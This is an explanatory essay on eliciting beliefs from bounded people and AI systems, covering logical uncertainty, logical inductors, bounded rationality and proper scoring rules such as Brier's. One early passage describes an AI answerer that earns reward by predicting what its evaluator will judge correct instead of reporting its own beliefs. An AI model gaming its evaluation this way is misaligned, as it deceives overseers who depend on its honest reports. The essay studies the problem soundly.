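# Eliciting the true beliefs of people and AI systems when computation is bounded

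## What is a true belief, and what can keep a questioner from hearing it?

Belief elicitation means getting an agent to report what it takes to be true, and how strongly. Economists elicit beliefs in laboratory experiments, forecasters collect probabilities from experts, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) question systems that may know things their makers do not. In each case, a questioner wants to learn what an answerer believes. The theory is well developed for answerers who know their own opinions and questioners who can later find out what was true. But people and machines have limited time, memory and computing power, and parts of the theory need revision when those limits matter.

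Suppose an examiner asks a student whether 8,051 is prime, meaning that the only whole numbers that divide it are 1 and itself. The student says it is. Three separate obstacles can keep the examiner from learning what the student believes.

One obstacle to hearing a true belief is a motive to hide it. A student who hopes for a place in an easier class gains by pretending to know less, and a student who thinks the examiner rewards confidence gains by hiding doubt.

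Another obstacle is that the student may not have done the division yet. The number comes from a school mathematics contest of about 1960 that the number theorist Pomerance (1996) recalls from his youth in *A Tale of Two Sieves*. Contestants had five minutes to factor 8,051 without pocket calculators. Pomerance was sure he could try every divisor up to the square root, about 90, in that time. But he guessed that the setter had a cleverer method in mind, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, began dividing too late and missed the problem. There was a cleverer method. Since 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), which is 83 × 97. If someone had asked Pomerance for a factor after two minutes, he would have been unable to give one because he hadn't found one yet, not because he was hiding it.

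The last obstacle is that the student may know more than the examiner can check. A student who says 8,051 is not prime can give the factors 83 and 97, and the examiner can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Checking becomes a serious problem when no such short demonstration exists, or when the answerer sees things that the questioner cannot. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In 1846 Johann Galle could observe Neptune through a telescope, while other astronomers had only inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. A drone and its human operator may receive the same laser measurements of a scene, but only the drone's software can turn them into the shapes of objects. Latent knowledge is what an AI system represents about the world that its questioner cannot observe or check.

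These obstacles need different remedies. Paying students to be candid does not help if they have not done the division, and giving them more time does not stop those who want to mislead the examiner. Neither remedy helps the examiner recognise a correct answer.

### Belief, credence and honesty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses "belief" to mean taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. Believing something doesn't require reflecting on it; most people believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), with 0.5 meaning that the person thinks the two equally likely. One standard way to measure a credence is by betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut should be willing to pay up to $0.75 for a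 ticket that pays $1 if it is open, which corresponds to a credence of 0.75. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a belief or a credence, from a plain question to a system of payments.

An honest answer matches what the answerer believes, even if the belief is false. Suppose a student makes a slip in division and concludes that a composite number is prime. She is honest but wrong if she says "prime", and dishonest but right if she says "not prime" to annoy the examiner. Friedl and colleagues formally define an honest answer as one that names the value the answerer considers most probable given what it has observed. On this definition, a student who leans only slightly towards "prime" gives the same honest answer as one who is almost certain, so a questioner who wants credences has to ask for more than a yes or no.

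Friedl and colleagues hold that an agent can always be honest, even when it doesn't know the truth, because it can still report its best guess. They also prove that if an agent is in a position to guess a fact correctly and is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers does not guarantee honesty, however, because an answerer can also earn the reward by working out what the evaluator will judge correct. Such an answerer is an evaluation simulator, or a human simulator when the evaluator is a person. Pomerance took a small step in this direction when, instead of dividing, he guessed at the intentions of the person who had chosen the number.

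A bounded agent has limited time, memory or computing power, so it does not see everything that follows from what it knows. Logical omniscience is the opposite idealisation, in which an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson opens *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) with Alan Turing's remark that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to this assumption, which Turing thought false but useful in many circumstances. For example, a student who can multiply and divide has all the information needed to factor 8,051, but still has to do the calculation.

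### Easy to check, hard to solve, hard even to check

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Multiplying two numbers of *n* digits by the school method takes roughly *n*² steps. Finding the product's prime factors takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of *n* steps by the fastest method that Aaronson reports for an ordinary computer, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. A proposed factorization is therefore easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Finished jigsaws and Sudoku puzzles are also quick to check, however long they took to solve.

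The qualifier "as far as anyone knows" is needed because most specialists assume, but nobody has proved, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. This is the question of whether P equals NP. Estimates of hardness can also turn out to be wrong. Pomerance recalls a 129-digit number that a *Scientific American* column of the 1970s described as safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years. It was factored by 1994, using a method he had invented.

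How easily a questioner can check an answer may also depend on what the answer is. A student working by hand can show that a number is not prime by naming a factor, but can support "prime" only with a page of failed divisions, which the examiner would have to go through. Computers can use efficient tests for primality, as Halpern and Pass (2011) point out in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. With such a test, a computer can establish that a very large number is not prime and still be unable to name a factor. An examiner without a computer would have to take that answer on trust.

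The answers to some questions are hard even to check. For example, to demonstrate the claim that White can force a win from the opening position in chess, an answerer would need to supply a winning reply to every line Black might choose, and the questioner would have to check an immense tree of games. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on the ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ computational steps, and mathematicians have proved that no method can achieve it on boards of arbitrary size in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the board's size. Questions about software can pose a similar problem. Someone who claims that a program contains an error can often produce an input that makes it fail, but someone who claims that it contains none has no comparable input to show. Friedl and colleagues use code with failures too subtle for a human engineer to detect as their example of a question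 on which training feedback fails.

### What there is to examine in a language model

Much of the recent evidence on elicitation concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

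Between input and output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations. The weights normally stay fixed while the model answers questions, but the activations differ for every text it processes. Unlike an examiner questioning a student, a researcher with access to the network can record these activations and train a probe, a small model meant to extract a piece of information from them, such as whether the network represents a sentence as true.

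Many current models also write out their working before giving a final answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, works somewhat like scratch paper, since later steps can draw on earlier ones. Its permitted length is one form of computation budget, which is the time, steps or tokens an answerer may use before it answers. The trace is still text the model produced, and it may leave out part of the computation that led to the answer.

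Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and so about where to look for one. On the representational view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role in thought, which makes the activations a sensible place to look. Dispositionalists look instead at the pattern of what an agent does and would do. They imagine a visitor from space who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what goes on inside his head. If a probe found a representation that never affected the model's answers, that would be weak evidence of belief on either view, because the representational view also requires that the representation be available for use.

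### Three readings of "true belief"

"True belief" here means a belief that an agent actually holds, whether or not it is correct. The phrase has one meaning for an agent without computational limits but at least three for a bounded agent, and these can give different results for the same student and the same number.

An agent's true belief can mean the answer it gives at once. Philosophers have long allowed that people believe things they have never put into words. Anyone who believes there are eight planets also believes, on most accounts, that there are fewer than eleven. A common criterion for such implicit belief is that the agent can swiftly derive the claim from something it explicitly believes. Swiftness is a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so no sharp line separates what a person implicitly believes from what she could merely work out. Familiarity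 doesn't provide a sharp line either. In Aaronson's example, a reader has probably come across the fact that 91 is not prime but may still need a moment to recall it, whereas almost nobody has come across the fact that 83,190 is not prime, yet almost everybody agrees on seeing the final zero.

A true belief can also mean the answer someone would give after reflection, but then we have to specify how much reflection. A quick student can settle the question about 8,051 in five minutes. With unlimited time, a careful reasoner would correctly answer every arithmetical question that a calculation can settle, so for those questions there would be no difference between an honest answer and a true one. A questioner who wants to know what this student thinks, rather than what arithmetic implies, therefore has to set a time limit.

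Whether people can answer a question depends on its wording as well as on how much time they have. In an example Aaronson borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but most cannot so easily give the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Similarly, an examiner who asks "Is 8,051 equal to 83 times 97?" will hear "yes" from students who had no opinion about the number a minute earlier, because her question supplies the factors, which are the hard part to find.

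On the third reading, an agent's true beliefs are the ones its choices reveal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as guides to action and as fixed points in deliberation, and conduct sometimes seems to be better evidence of belief than speech. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, considers a person who endorses a claim with complete sincerity whenever she thinks about it, but whose spontaneous reactions and decisions conflict with it. Although she is truthful, asking her again will not settle what she believes.

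But choices depend on what people want as well as what they believe. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if she minds getting wet. A person may be convinced that a ladder is stable and still test it before climbing, because a fall could injure her. Halpern and Pass offer a case close to the examiner's, in which a person wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a given number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and may instead say "pass" and collect $1. They expect many people to pass on all but simple numbers. Yet someone who cared only about the average payoff should guess whenever her credence in the likelier answer exceeds 0.5005, because her expected gain is then more than $1. If a person with a definite hunch passes, she does so because she dislikes losing $1,000. The questioner would therefore have to know her attitude to risk before inferring her credence from her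 choice.

### What the classical picture assumes

The classical theory of elicitation assumes a simpler answerer. In the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage, a rational agent assigns a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome, then picks the act with the highest expected utility. Such an agent has its credence before anyone asks, so only a motive to misreport can keep the questioner from hearing it. The questioner can address that motive by paying the agent according to a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the reported probability and the actual outcome.

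The first effect of bounded computation is that an agent has no ready-made credence. Arithmetic implies that 8,051 is not prime, so an agent that respected all of logic would be certain of this from the start, with no doubt to report. Halpern and Pass allow for doubt by including "impossible" states, in which a composite number counts as prime. An agent that cannot do the computation may give such states some probability.

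We also can't assume that asking about a belief leaves it unchanged. The question may prompt a bounded agent to start computing, and a larger payment may lead it to compute more, so the questioner may hear a belief that didn't exist before she offered the money. If she is bounded too, she may never learn the outcome that determines the payment. She can settle a bet on tomorrow's rain by waiting a day, but waiting won't settle a bet on the result of a perfectly played game of chess.

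Theorists seldom drop all of these assumptions together. Friedl and colleagues analyze the case where the questioner cannot check answers, but they set aside differences in computing power and assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world. Their claim that honesty is always attainable relies on this optimal use. A student who has not yet done the division has not made optimal use of what she knows, so it is less clear which answer of hers would count as the honest one.

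## What does an agent believe before it has worked out the answer?

A student who has not yet tried dividing 8,051 by anything can still sensibly estimate how likely it is to be prime. Near a large number *N*, about one whole number in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 8,051 this is about one in nine, so a student who knows the rule and nothing else about the number might start with a credence of 0.11 that it is prime.

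She then notices that the number is odd. Half of the whole numbers near 8,051 are even and none of those is prime, so her credence that it is prime doubles. Ruling out 3 as a factor removes a third of the remaining candidates but no primes, which multiplies her credence by 3/2. In general, ruling out a prime factor *p* multiplies it by *p*/(*p* − 1).

| Primes she has tried | Credence that 8,051 is prime |
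|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.42 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 0.49 |
| Every prime up to 79 | 0.89 |
| Every prime up to 83 | 0 |

If she works upwards in order, she is most confident that the number is prime just before she finds out that it isn't.

The figures also depend on how she reasons from her divisions. The multiplication rule treats each division as independent evidence, which is only roughly right. A number of this size that is not divisible by any of the 24 primes below its square root is certainly prime, but the rule gives it a probability of only 0.91. A more patient student with a list of primes could instead count the numbers that remain possible. Between 7,000 and 9,000 there are 217 primes and only eight composite numbers with no prime factor below 83. After dividing by every prime up to 79 without finding a factor, she would put the chance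 that her number is prime at 0.96, while the student using the multiplication rule would say 0.89 after the same divisions.

She observed nothing new about the world during any of this, and 8,051 was composite throughout. Which of these numbers was her belief?

### Why standard probability leaves no room for her doubt

Standard probability theory requires an agent to give credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, even before it has worked out which is which. This follows from the law that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In the logician's sense of "implies", every statement implies every truth of arithmetic, so an arithmetical truth must be at least as probable as anything the agent is certain of. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a reasoner who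 obeys the law must be at least as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

They contrast this logical uncertainty with uncertainty about the world. We may be unsure what a known program will output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, which we can resolve only by looking at the coin. We may also be unsure because we haven't worked out what the program does, which we can resolve just by thinking. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives a principled way to handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the program.

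Savage's theory of personal probability has this consequence, and he acknowledged the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Remote digits of π became the standard illustration. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Hacking points out that someone who has to bet on such a digit can comply fully with the theory only by computing it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He proposed weakening the rule, so that a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one. This lets the student keep her 0.49 until she divides by 83, but it would also let her have 0.03 or 0.97. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to all proposals that relax the law until someone finds a proof, because such proposals don't specify what the probability should be in the meantime.

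The statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probabilities" for credences that change through thought alone. For example, a chess program's estimate of its winning chances changes as it searches, even though neither side has moved. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because making them obey also takes computation. The same objection applies to the impossible states of Halpern and Pass, in which 8,051 counts as prime, because an agent that cannot finish a division may also be unable to keep its probabilities for the possible results consistent.

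A well-known argument for obeying the laws of probability anyway is that an agent whose credences break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But in the classical version, the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the agent does not. Suppose the student will pay 49 cents for a ticket worth $1 if 8,051 is prime. A bookmaker who has tried dividing by 83 knows the ticket is worthless and can sell her as many as she wants. By this standard she is irrational because somebody else has done more arithmetic, which seems too harsh. Garrabrant and colleagues report that philosophers have called for weaker versions since the 1960s.

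### Where her belief might be

On an interpretationist view, an agent believes whatever an observer would have to attribute to it to make the best sense of its behaviour. The view is close to dispositionalism, and researchers have started to test it on language models. The beliefs it assigns to the student depend on how long a stretch of her behaviour the observer considers, so he has to choose a time before he can say what she believes. To predict how she will bet in the ten seconds after her fourth division, he should attribute a credence of 0.49. To predict what she will have written after half an hour, he should attribute the belief that 8,051 is composite, because she is disposed to go on dividing and will reach 83. If he allows unlimited time, she counts as logically omniscient about such questions.

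Other philosophers make belief relative to a question. Stalnaker takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "8,051 is composite" and "2 is even" are both true in every possible world, so they have the same content. It therefore seems that nobody could believe one without the other. Stalnaker offers two explanations for the student's apparent ignorance that 8,051 is composite. She may fail to see that the sentence expresses that content, or she may hold her information in separate fragments, not all of which she uses for the same tasks. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea of fragments by replacing a single list of beliefs with a table that pairs each kind of prompt with the information the agent can reach when responding to it. For example, many people cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one.

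This kind of table works for the student who says "yes" to "Is 8,051 equal to 83 times 97?" and shrugs at "Is 8,051 prime?" It is less useful for describing how her probability rose from 0.11 to 0.49, because the examiner's question stayed the same. We could add a row for the question after each division. This would describe the rise, but it wouldn't show whether 0.49 was a reasonable probability for her to reach.

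If a belief is a stored representation, the question has a more definite answer, which is often that the agent has no belief yet. To separate what a reasoner already knows from what it could infer, Garrabrant and colleagues have it write its credences in a kind of spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Before the examiner speaks, the student's sheet has no entry for 8,051, so an examiner who could read it would learn nothing about that number. In the formal version, a sentence without an entry has the value 0, and so does its negation, so the zero is a placeholder and doesn't mean disbelief.

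When eliciting a credence, it seems best to state the computation budget with it, as in "0.49 that 8,051 is prime, after four divisions". Experiments on thinking time vary this budget. Hacking's gap remains, because stating the budget doesn't determine which credence a reasoner ought to have at a given point in its work.

### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues fill part of the gap by keeping the bookmakers but limiting how much they can compute. Their reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. Each day it must buy and sell shares in the sentences at those prices, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The price of a sentence is the reasoner's credence in it. Meanwhile, a deductive process, which they compare to a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs, publishes a growing list of theorems.

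Traders study the history of prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if it can prepare its orders for day *n* in a number of steps that never exceeds some fixed power of *n*, so its time limit grows each day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, describes this particular definition of efficiency as not crucial.

On any day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that the published theorems leave open. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader has a few dollars at risk until the theorem is published, and then makes a certain 50 cents every day forever. A logical inductor is a reasoner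 that no efficient trader exploits.

It isn't obvious that such a reasoner can exist, because its prices have to withstand traders whose orders depend on those prices. For example, a sentence can be defined to be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying it below 50 cents to selling it at 50 cents or above, no price would balance the market. The theory therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues combine a growing list of traders into a single supertrader and set each day's prices so that the supertrader gains nothing by trading. They prove that a computer can do this for any deductive process.

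Many properties follow from the one requirement, and the proofs usually describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed. For example, the price of every sentence must eventually settle down, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

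A logical inductor can also become confident in a sentence long before it is proved. Suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For any particular input *n*, it can be proved by running the program, but this may take years. The sentence "on input *n* the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in this sentence on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, no matter how long after day *n* the proof arrives. If the digits of π it is asked about are too remote for any efficient method to predict, its credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

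These are good properties for an answerer to have, but they don't determine what it should say about 8,051. Trial division settles whether *n* is prime in fewer than √*n* divisions, which an efficient trader has time for on day *n*. A logical inductor's day-*n* credence in the right answer must therefore approach 1 as *n* grows. But a reasoner remains a logical inductor if we alter its prices on any finite number of days, so it could be 99% sure on day 8,051 that 8,051 is prime and still qualify. The guarantee is about an infinite sequence of questions, so it doesn't constrain the answers to the few that an examiner asks.

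Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, it has no way to choose what to think about, and the known bounds on how fast its credences improve are poor. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task, so a questioner wouldn't know how long to wait. Also, no computable method can both be consistent in the limit and become certain of every universal claim as it sees more instances.

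### Learning what to bet

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from choices instead. In each round, their agent picks one of several options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. They compare the agent with a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it.

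A boundedly rational agent in their sense meets two requirements. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. This means that the agent must keep following the hypothesis's recommendations, and the rewards must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

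Their main example shows how this produces a credence of one half. In round *t* the agent can choose either a sure payment of *x* or a payment equal to the binary digit of π at position 2 to the power *t*, which is 0 or 1. These positions soon become so remote that, as far as anyone knows, the agent can do no better than guess. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *x*. The agent always receives that amount by following it, so it can't go on estimating less than *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½. If the rounds in which the agent tests it are unrelated to the digits, the payments average at least what was promised, and the agent can't go on estimating less than that either.

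In the long run, then, the agent must expect at least the larger of *x* and ½. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much, which it can do only by taking the digit when *x* is below ½ and the sure payment when *x* is above ½. We can infer a credence of one half from the payment at which it switches. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that eventually adds up to enough for it to bid again, though the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero. The agent needs slightly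 more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, this is unavoidable when those hypotheses include all that can be computed within a given time limit.

The theory also covers questions about the agent's own behaviour, where omniscience is contradictory as well as unrealistic. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain ½ and an option that pays 1 if its own program would take the certain ½ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it was about to take, and would then prefer the other one. An agent that satisfies the two requirements instead learns that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, and in the long run it takes the certain ½ almost every time.

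As with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit, so the agent must converge to betting at even odds on π but doesn't have to start there. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could give us the odds at which to bet in practice on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their agent also reveals less to a questioner than a logical inductor does, since it estimates only the reward for the option it takes and assigns no probabilities to sentences. We don't yet know whether some version of the theory would also make the agent's estimates consistent with one another.

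### Limits on the answerer and on the observer

Even if we ask for less than full rationality, credences that are both quick to compute and reasonably tidy can be out of reach. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), which studies what is possible for reasoners with limited information, computing power or communication, includes a result of this kind about circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates that accepts or rejects each string of zeros and ones, and the task is to estimate what share of strings it accepts without trying them all.

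Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient estimator meets all three of these modest-looking conditions on such estimates. Linearity requires the estimate for a sum of quantities to equal the sum of their separate estimates. Respect for proofs requires an estimate to agree with any proof the estimator has received about the quantity. The third condition is that the estimate lies between 0 and 1, since a share can't be negative or exceed the whole.

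A small example illustrates the conflict, although it proves nothing by itself. Suppose an estimator puts the share of accepted strings at 0.30 and, by a separate rough argument, the share of strings that are accepted and begin with a 1 at 0.40. Linearity then forces an estimate of −0.10 for strings that are accepted and begin with a 0. Raising this estimate to 0 breaks linearity. The estimator could revise one of the other figures, but there are so many ways to divide the strings that keeping all the estimates consistent is itself a large computation.

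An examiner should therefore be slow to infer bad faith from inconsistent probabilities. A student may give 0.5 to "8,051 is prime", 0.4 to "its smallest factor above 1 is below 50" and 0.3 to "it is composite, with no factor between 1 and 50". These sum to 1.2 instead of 1, but each may be her honest best estimate, reached by a different shortcut.

Logicians have modelled bounded reasoners that attribute beliefs and rules of inference to one another, and have proved that when computing resources and memory are limited, correct attribution cannot be guaranteed, even in the limit. Suppose two students who know the same arithmetic are dividing 8,051 by primes to see whether it is prime. One starts at 2 and works upwards, reaching the factor 83 on her twenty-third division. The other works downwards from the square root, tries 89, and reaches 83 on his second. After five divisions, she leans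 towards "prime" and he knows that the number is composite. An examiner who knows only what they started with and which rules they use can't tell which student believes which. If the students also have to forget some results to make room for others, the examiner can't rely on waiting until both have derived everything.

The proposed remedy is to attribute a reasoning strategy as well, meaning an order of preference among the formulas a reasoner might derive next. A bounded observer who knows another agent's strategy attributes beliefs correctly in the limit. In the example, the examiner would need to know which student starts from the top. To say what either student believes at a particular moment, the examiner would also need to know how fast that student divides.

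## How can payment for accuracy bring out a probability?

An examiner who asks the student for her credence after four divisions can't be sure she will report it accurately. One old remedy is to make her bet. *The Measurement of Belief* lists the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti first among the developers of the formal theory, and both used betting to measure how strongly a person believes something. In one version, the student names a price for a ticket worth $1 if 8,051 is prime, and the examiner chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Suppose her credence is 0.49. If she says 60 cents, he can sell her a ticket for 11 cents more than she thinks it is worth, and if she says 40 cents, he can buy one from her for 9 cents less than she thinks it is worth.

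This works only if she thinks the examiner knows no more than she does. If he knows the answer, he will sell when the number is composite and buy when it is prime, so she loses either way. If her credence that the number is prime is 0.49, she loses least on average by naming a price of zero, and if it is 0.51, by naming $1. The examiner then learns little more from her price than which answer she thinks more likely. Ramsey also worried that proposing a bet could change the opinion it was meant to measure.

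Dislike of risk causes a different distortion. In *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides on experimental economics, Healy (2026) considers a choice between $100 if an event happens, $100 if it doesn't, and $75 for certain. Someone who cares only about the average payoff bets on the event when her credence is above 0.75. If she instead values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25, she takes the $75 unless her credence is above 0.87 or below 0.13.

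### The quadratic rule

A scoring rule fixes every payment in advance, so the examiner has no side to choose. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. The forecaster reports a probability *q*, the outcome *o* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and she receives

1 − (*q* − *o*)².

If her credence in rain is *p*, her expected payment is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*p* − *q*)².

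Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise. She therefore maximizes her average payment by reporting honestly, and misreporting lowers it by (*p* − *q*)².

| Report, with a credence of 0.7 | Payment if it rains | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

By exaggerating, she gains 0.08 if it rains and loses 0.32 if it doesn't. Since she thinks rain is 70% likely, she expects to lose 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 by which she exaggerates.

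A rule is proper if an honest report always earns at least as much on average as any other, and strictly proper if the honest report always earns more. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, the examiner could pay *q*, the reported probability of rain, if it rains and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 would then expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1. Under this rule, she should always report 0 or 1.

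### Punishing confident mistakes

Another strictly proper rule, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, pays ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. These payments are never positive, so in practice the questioner adds a fixed fee. The two rules differ most when a forecaster was nearly certain of something false.

| Report for an event that does not happen | Loss compared with a perfect forecast, quadratic rule | Loss, logarithmic rule |
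|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The logarithmic rule is better at separating small probabilities. A forecaster might report 0.1% when she believes a flood has a 1% chance, or 90% when she believes it has a 70% chance. Under the quadratic rule, the first misreport reduces her expected payment by only about a five-hundredth as much as the second. Under the logarithmic rule, it reduces her expected payment by about an eleventh as much. But no fixed fee can cover an infinite loss, so a questioner using the logarithmic rule has to forbid reports too close to 0 or 1, or accept that a forecaster could go bankrupt.

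Leonard Savage doubted that money could bring out very small probabilities. A Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), quotes at length from the practical section that ends his 1971 article on elicitation. Savage thought that if the stakes were large enough to matter for one-in-a-million events, the expert's attitude to money would distort her answers. He considered asking about many cases at once, such as the number of quadruplets in the next million American births, instead of one couple's chance of having quadruplets. But an expert who knows that the mother is very young and herself a twin will not find many similar cases to count.

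Many other rules are strictly proper, and they share a structure. Each possible report gives the forecaster a pair of payments, one for each outcome. The expected payment from that pair, plotted against her credence, is a straight line. A forecaster who wants the highest expected payment picks the report whose line is highest at her credence. For honesty to be best everywhere, the line for each report must touch the upper edge of the collection at the matching credence, and that edge must curve upwards. The lines are then tangents to a strictly convex function. John McCarthy stated a version of this result in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery later gave a complete characterisation for general kinds of outcome, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts.

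### What a single number can reveal

A questioner may want a summary of someone's beliefs about a quantity rather than the probability of one event. Suppose the examiner asks how many of ten contestants will factor 8,051 in time. Giving a probability for each number from 0 to 10 would be a lot of work for the student. If the examiner asks for a single number and pays her a fixed sum minus the squared error, she does best by reporting the mean of her distribution. If he subtracts the absolute error, she should report the median.

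No such rule exists for the variance, which measures how spread out a student's distribution is. Her variance is zero if she is certain that nobody will succeed, and also if she is certain that all ten will. A rule that elicited the variance would therefore have to pay most for a report of zero both when nobody succeeds and when all ten do. But then zero would also be her best report if she thought each of these outcomes 50% likely, even though her variance would be 25.

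*Eliciting Properties of Probability Distributions* (Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, 2008) gives a general condition for when a scoring rule can elicit a property directly. If two distributions have the same value of the property, every mixture of them must have that value too. The variance fails this condition, but the examiner can still obtain it by asking for the mean of the quantity and the mean of its square, then subtracting the square of the first from the second.

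### Paying in chances to win

The calculation showing that honesty is optimal assumed that the forecaster wants the highest average payment. If the value she places on money is proportional to its square root and her credence is 0.7, her best report under the quadratic rule is about 0.65, because a report nearer 0.5 makes her payment depend less on the weather. Savage preferred to address this by keeping the payments small or even symbolic, on top of the expert's usual fee. He recognised the drawback, which is that larger payments give experts a reason to think harder before they answer.

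A different remedy, the binarised rule, pays the forecaster in chances to win a prize. Her report earns a score between 0 and 1 under the quadratic rule, and the questioner then runs a lottery in which her probability of winning, say, $8 equals that score. If she reports 0.7, she has a 91% chance of the prize if it rains and a 51% chance if it doesn't. Because she either wins the prize or gets nothing, her best strategy is to maximise her chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. If her credence is 0.7, her overall chance is 79% if she reports it honestly and 75% if she reports 0.9.

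This argument still assumes that she combines her credence with the lottery's stated odds as if both were ordinary probabilities. Healy describes the experimental evidence on this assumption as mostly negative, though some experiments with scoring rules support it. How people respond to the binarised rule is a separate question from whether it works in theory.

He prefers a version that requires less of the forecaster. She sees a list of 100 rows, each offering a choice between "$8 if it rains" and "$8 with probability *k*%", with *k* running from 1 to 100. She states the point at which she would switch from the first option to the second, and the questioner draws one row at random and gives her the option she chose on it. If she misstates her switching point, she chooses the option she likes less on some rows. This lowers her chance of winning by only (*p* − *q*)²/2, half as much as under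 the binarised quadratic rule, but she can see that she should be honest without multiplying any probabilities.

### When the outcome never arrives

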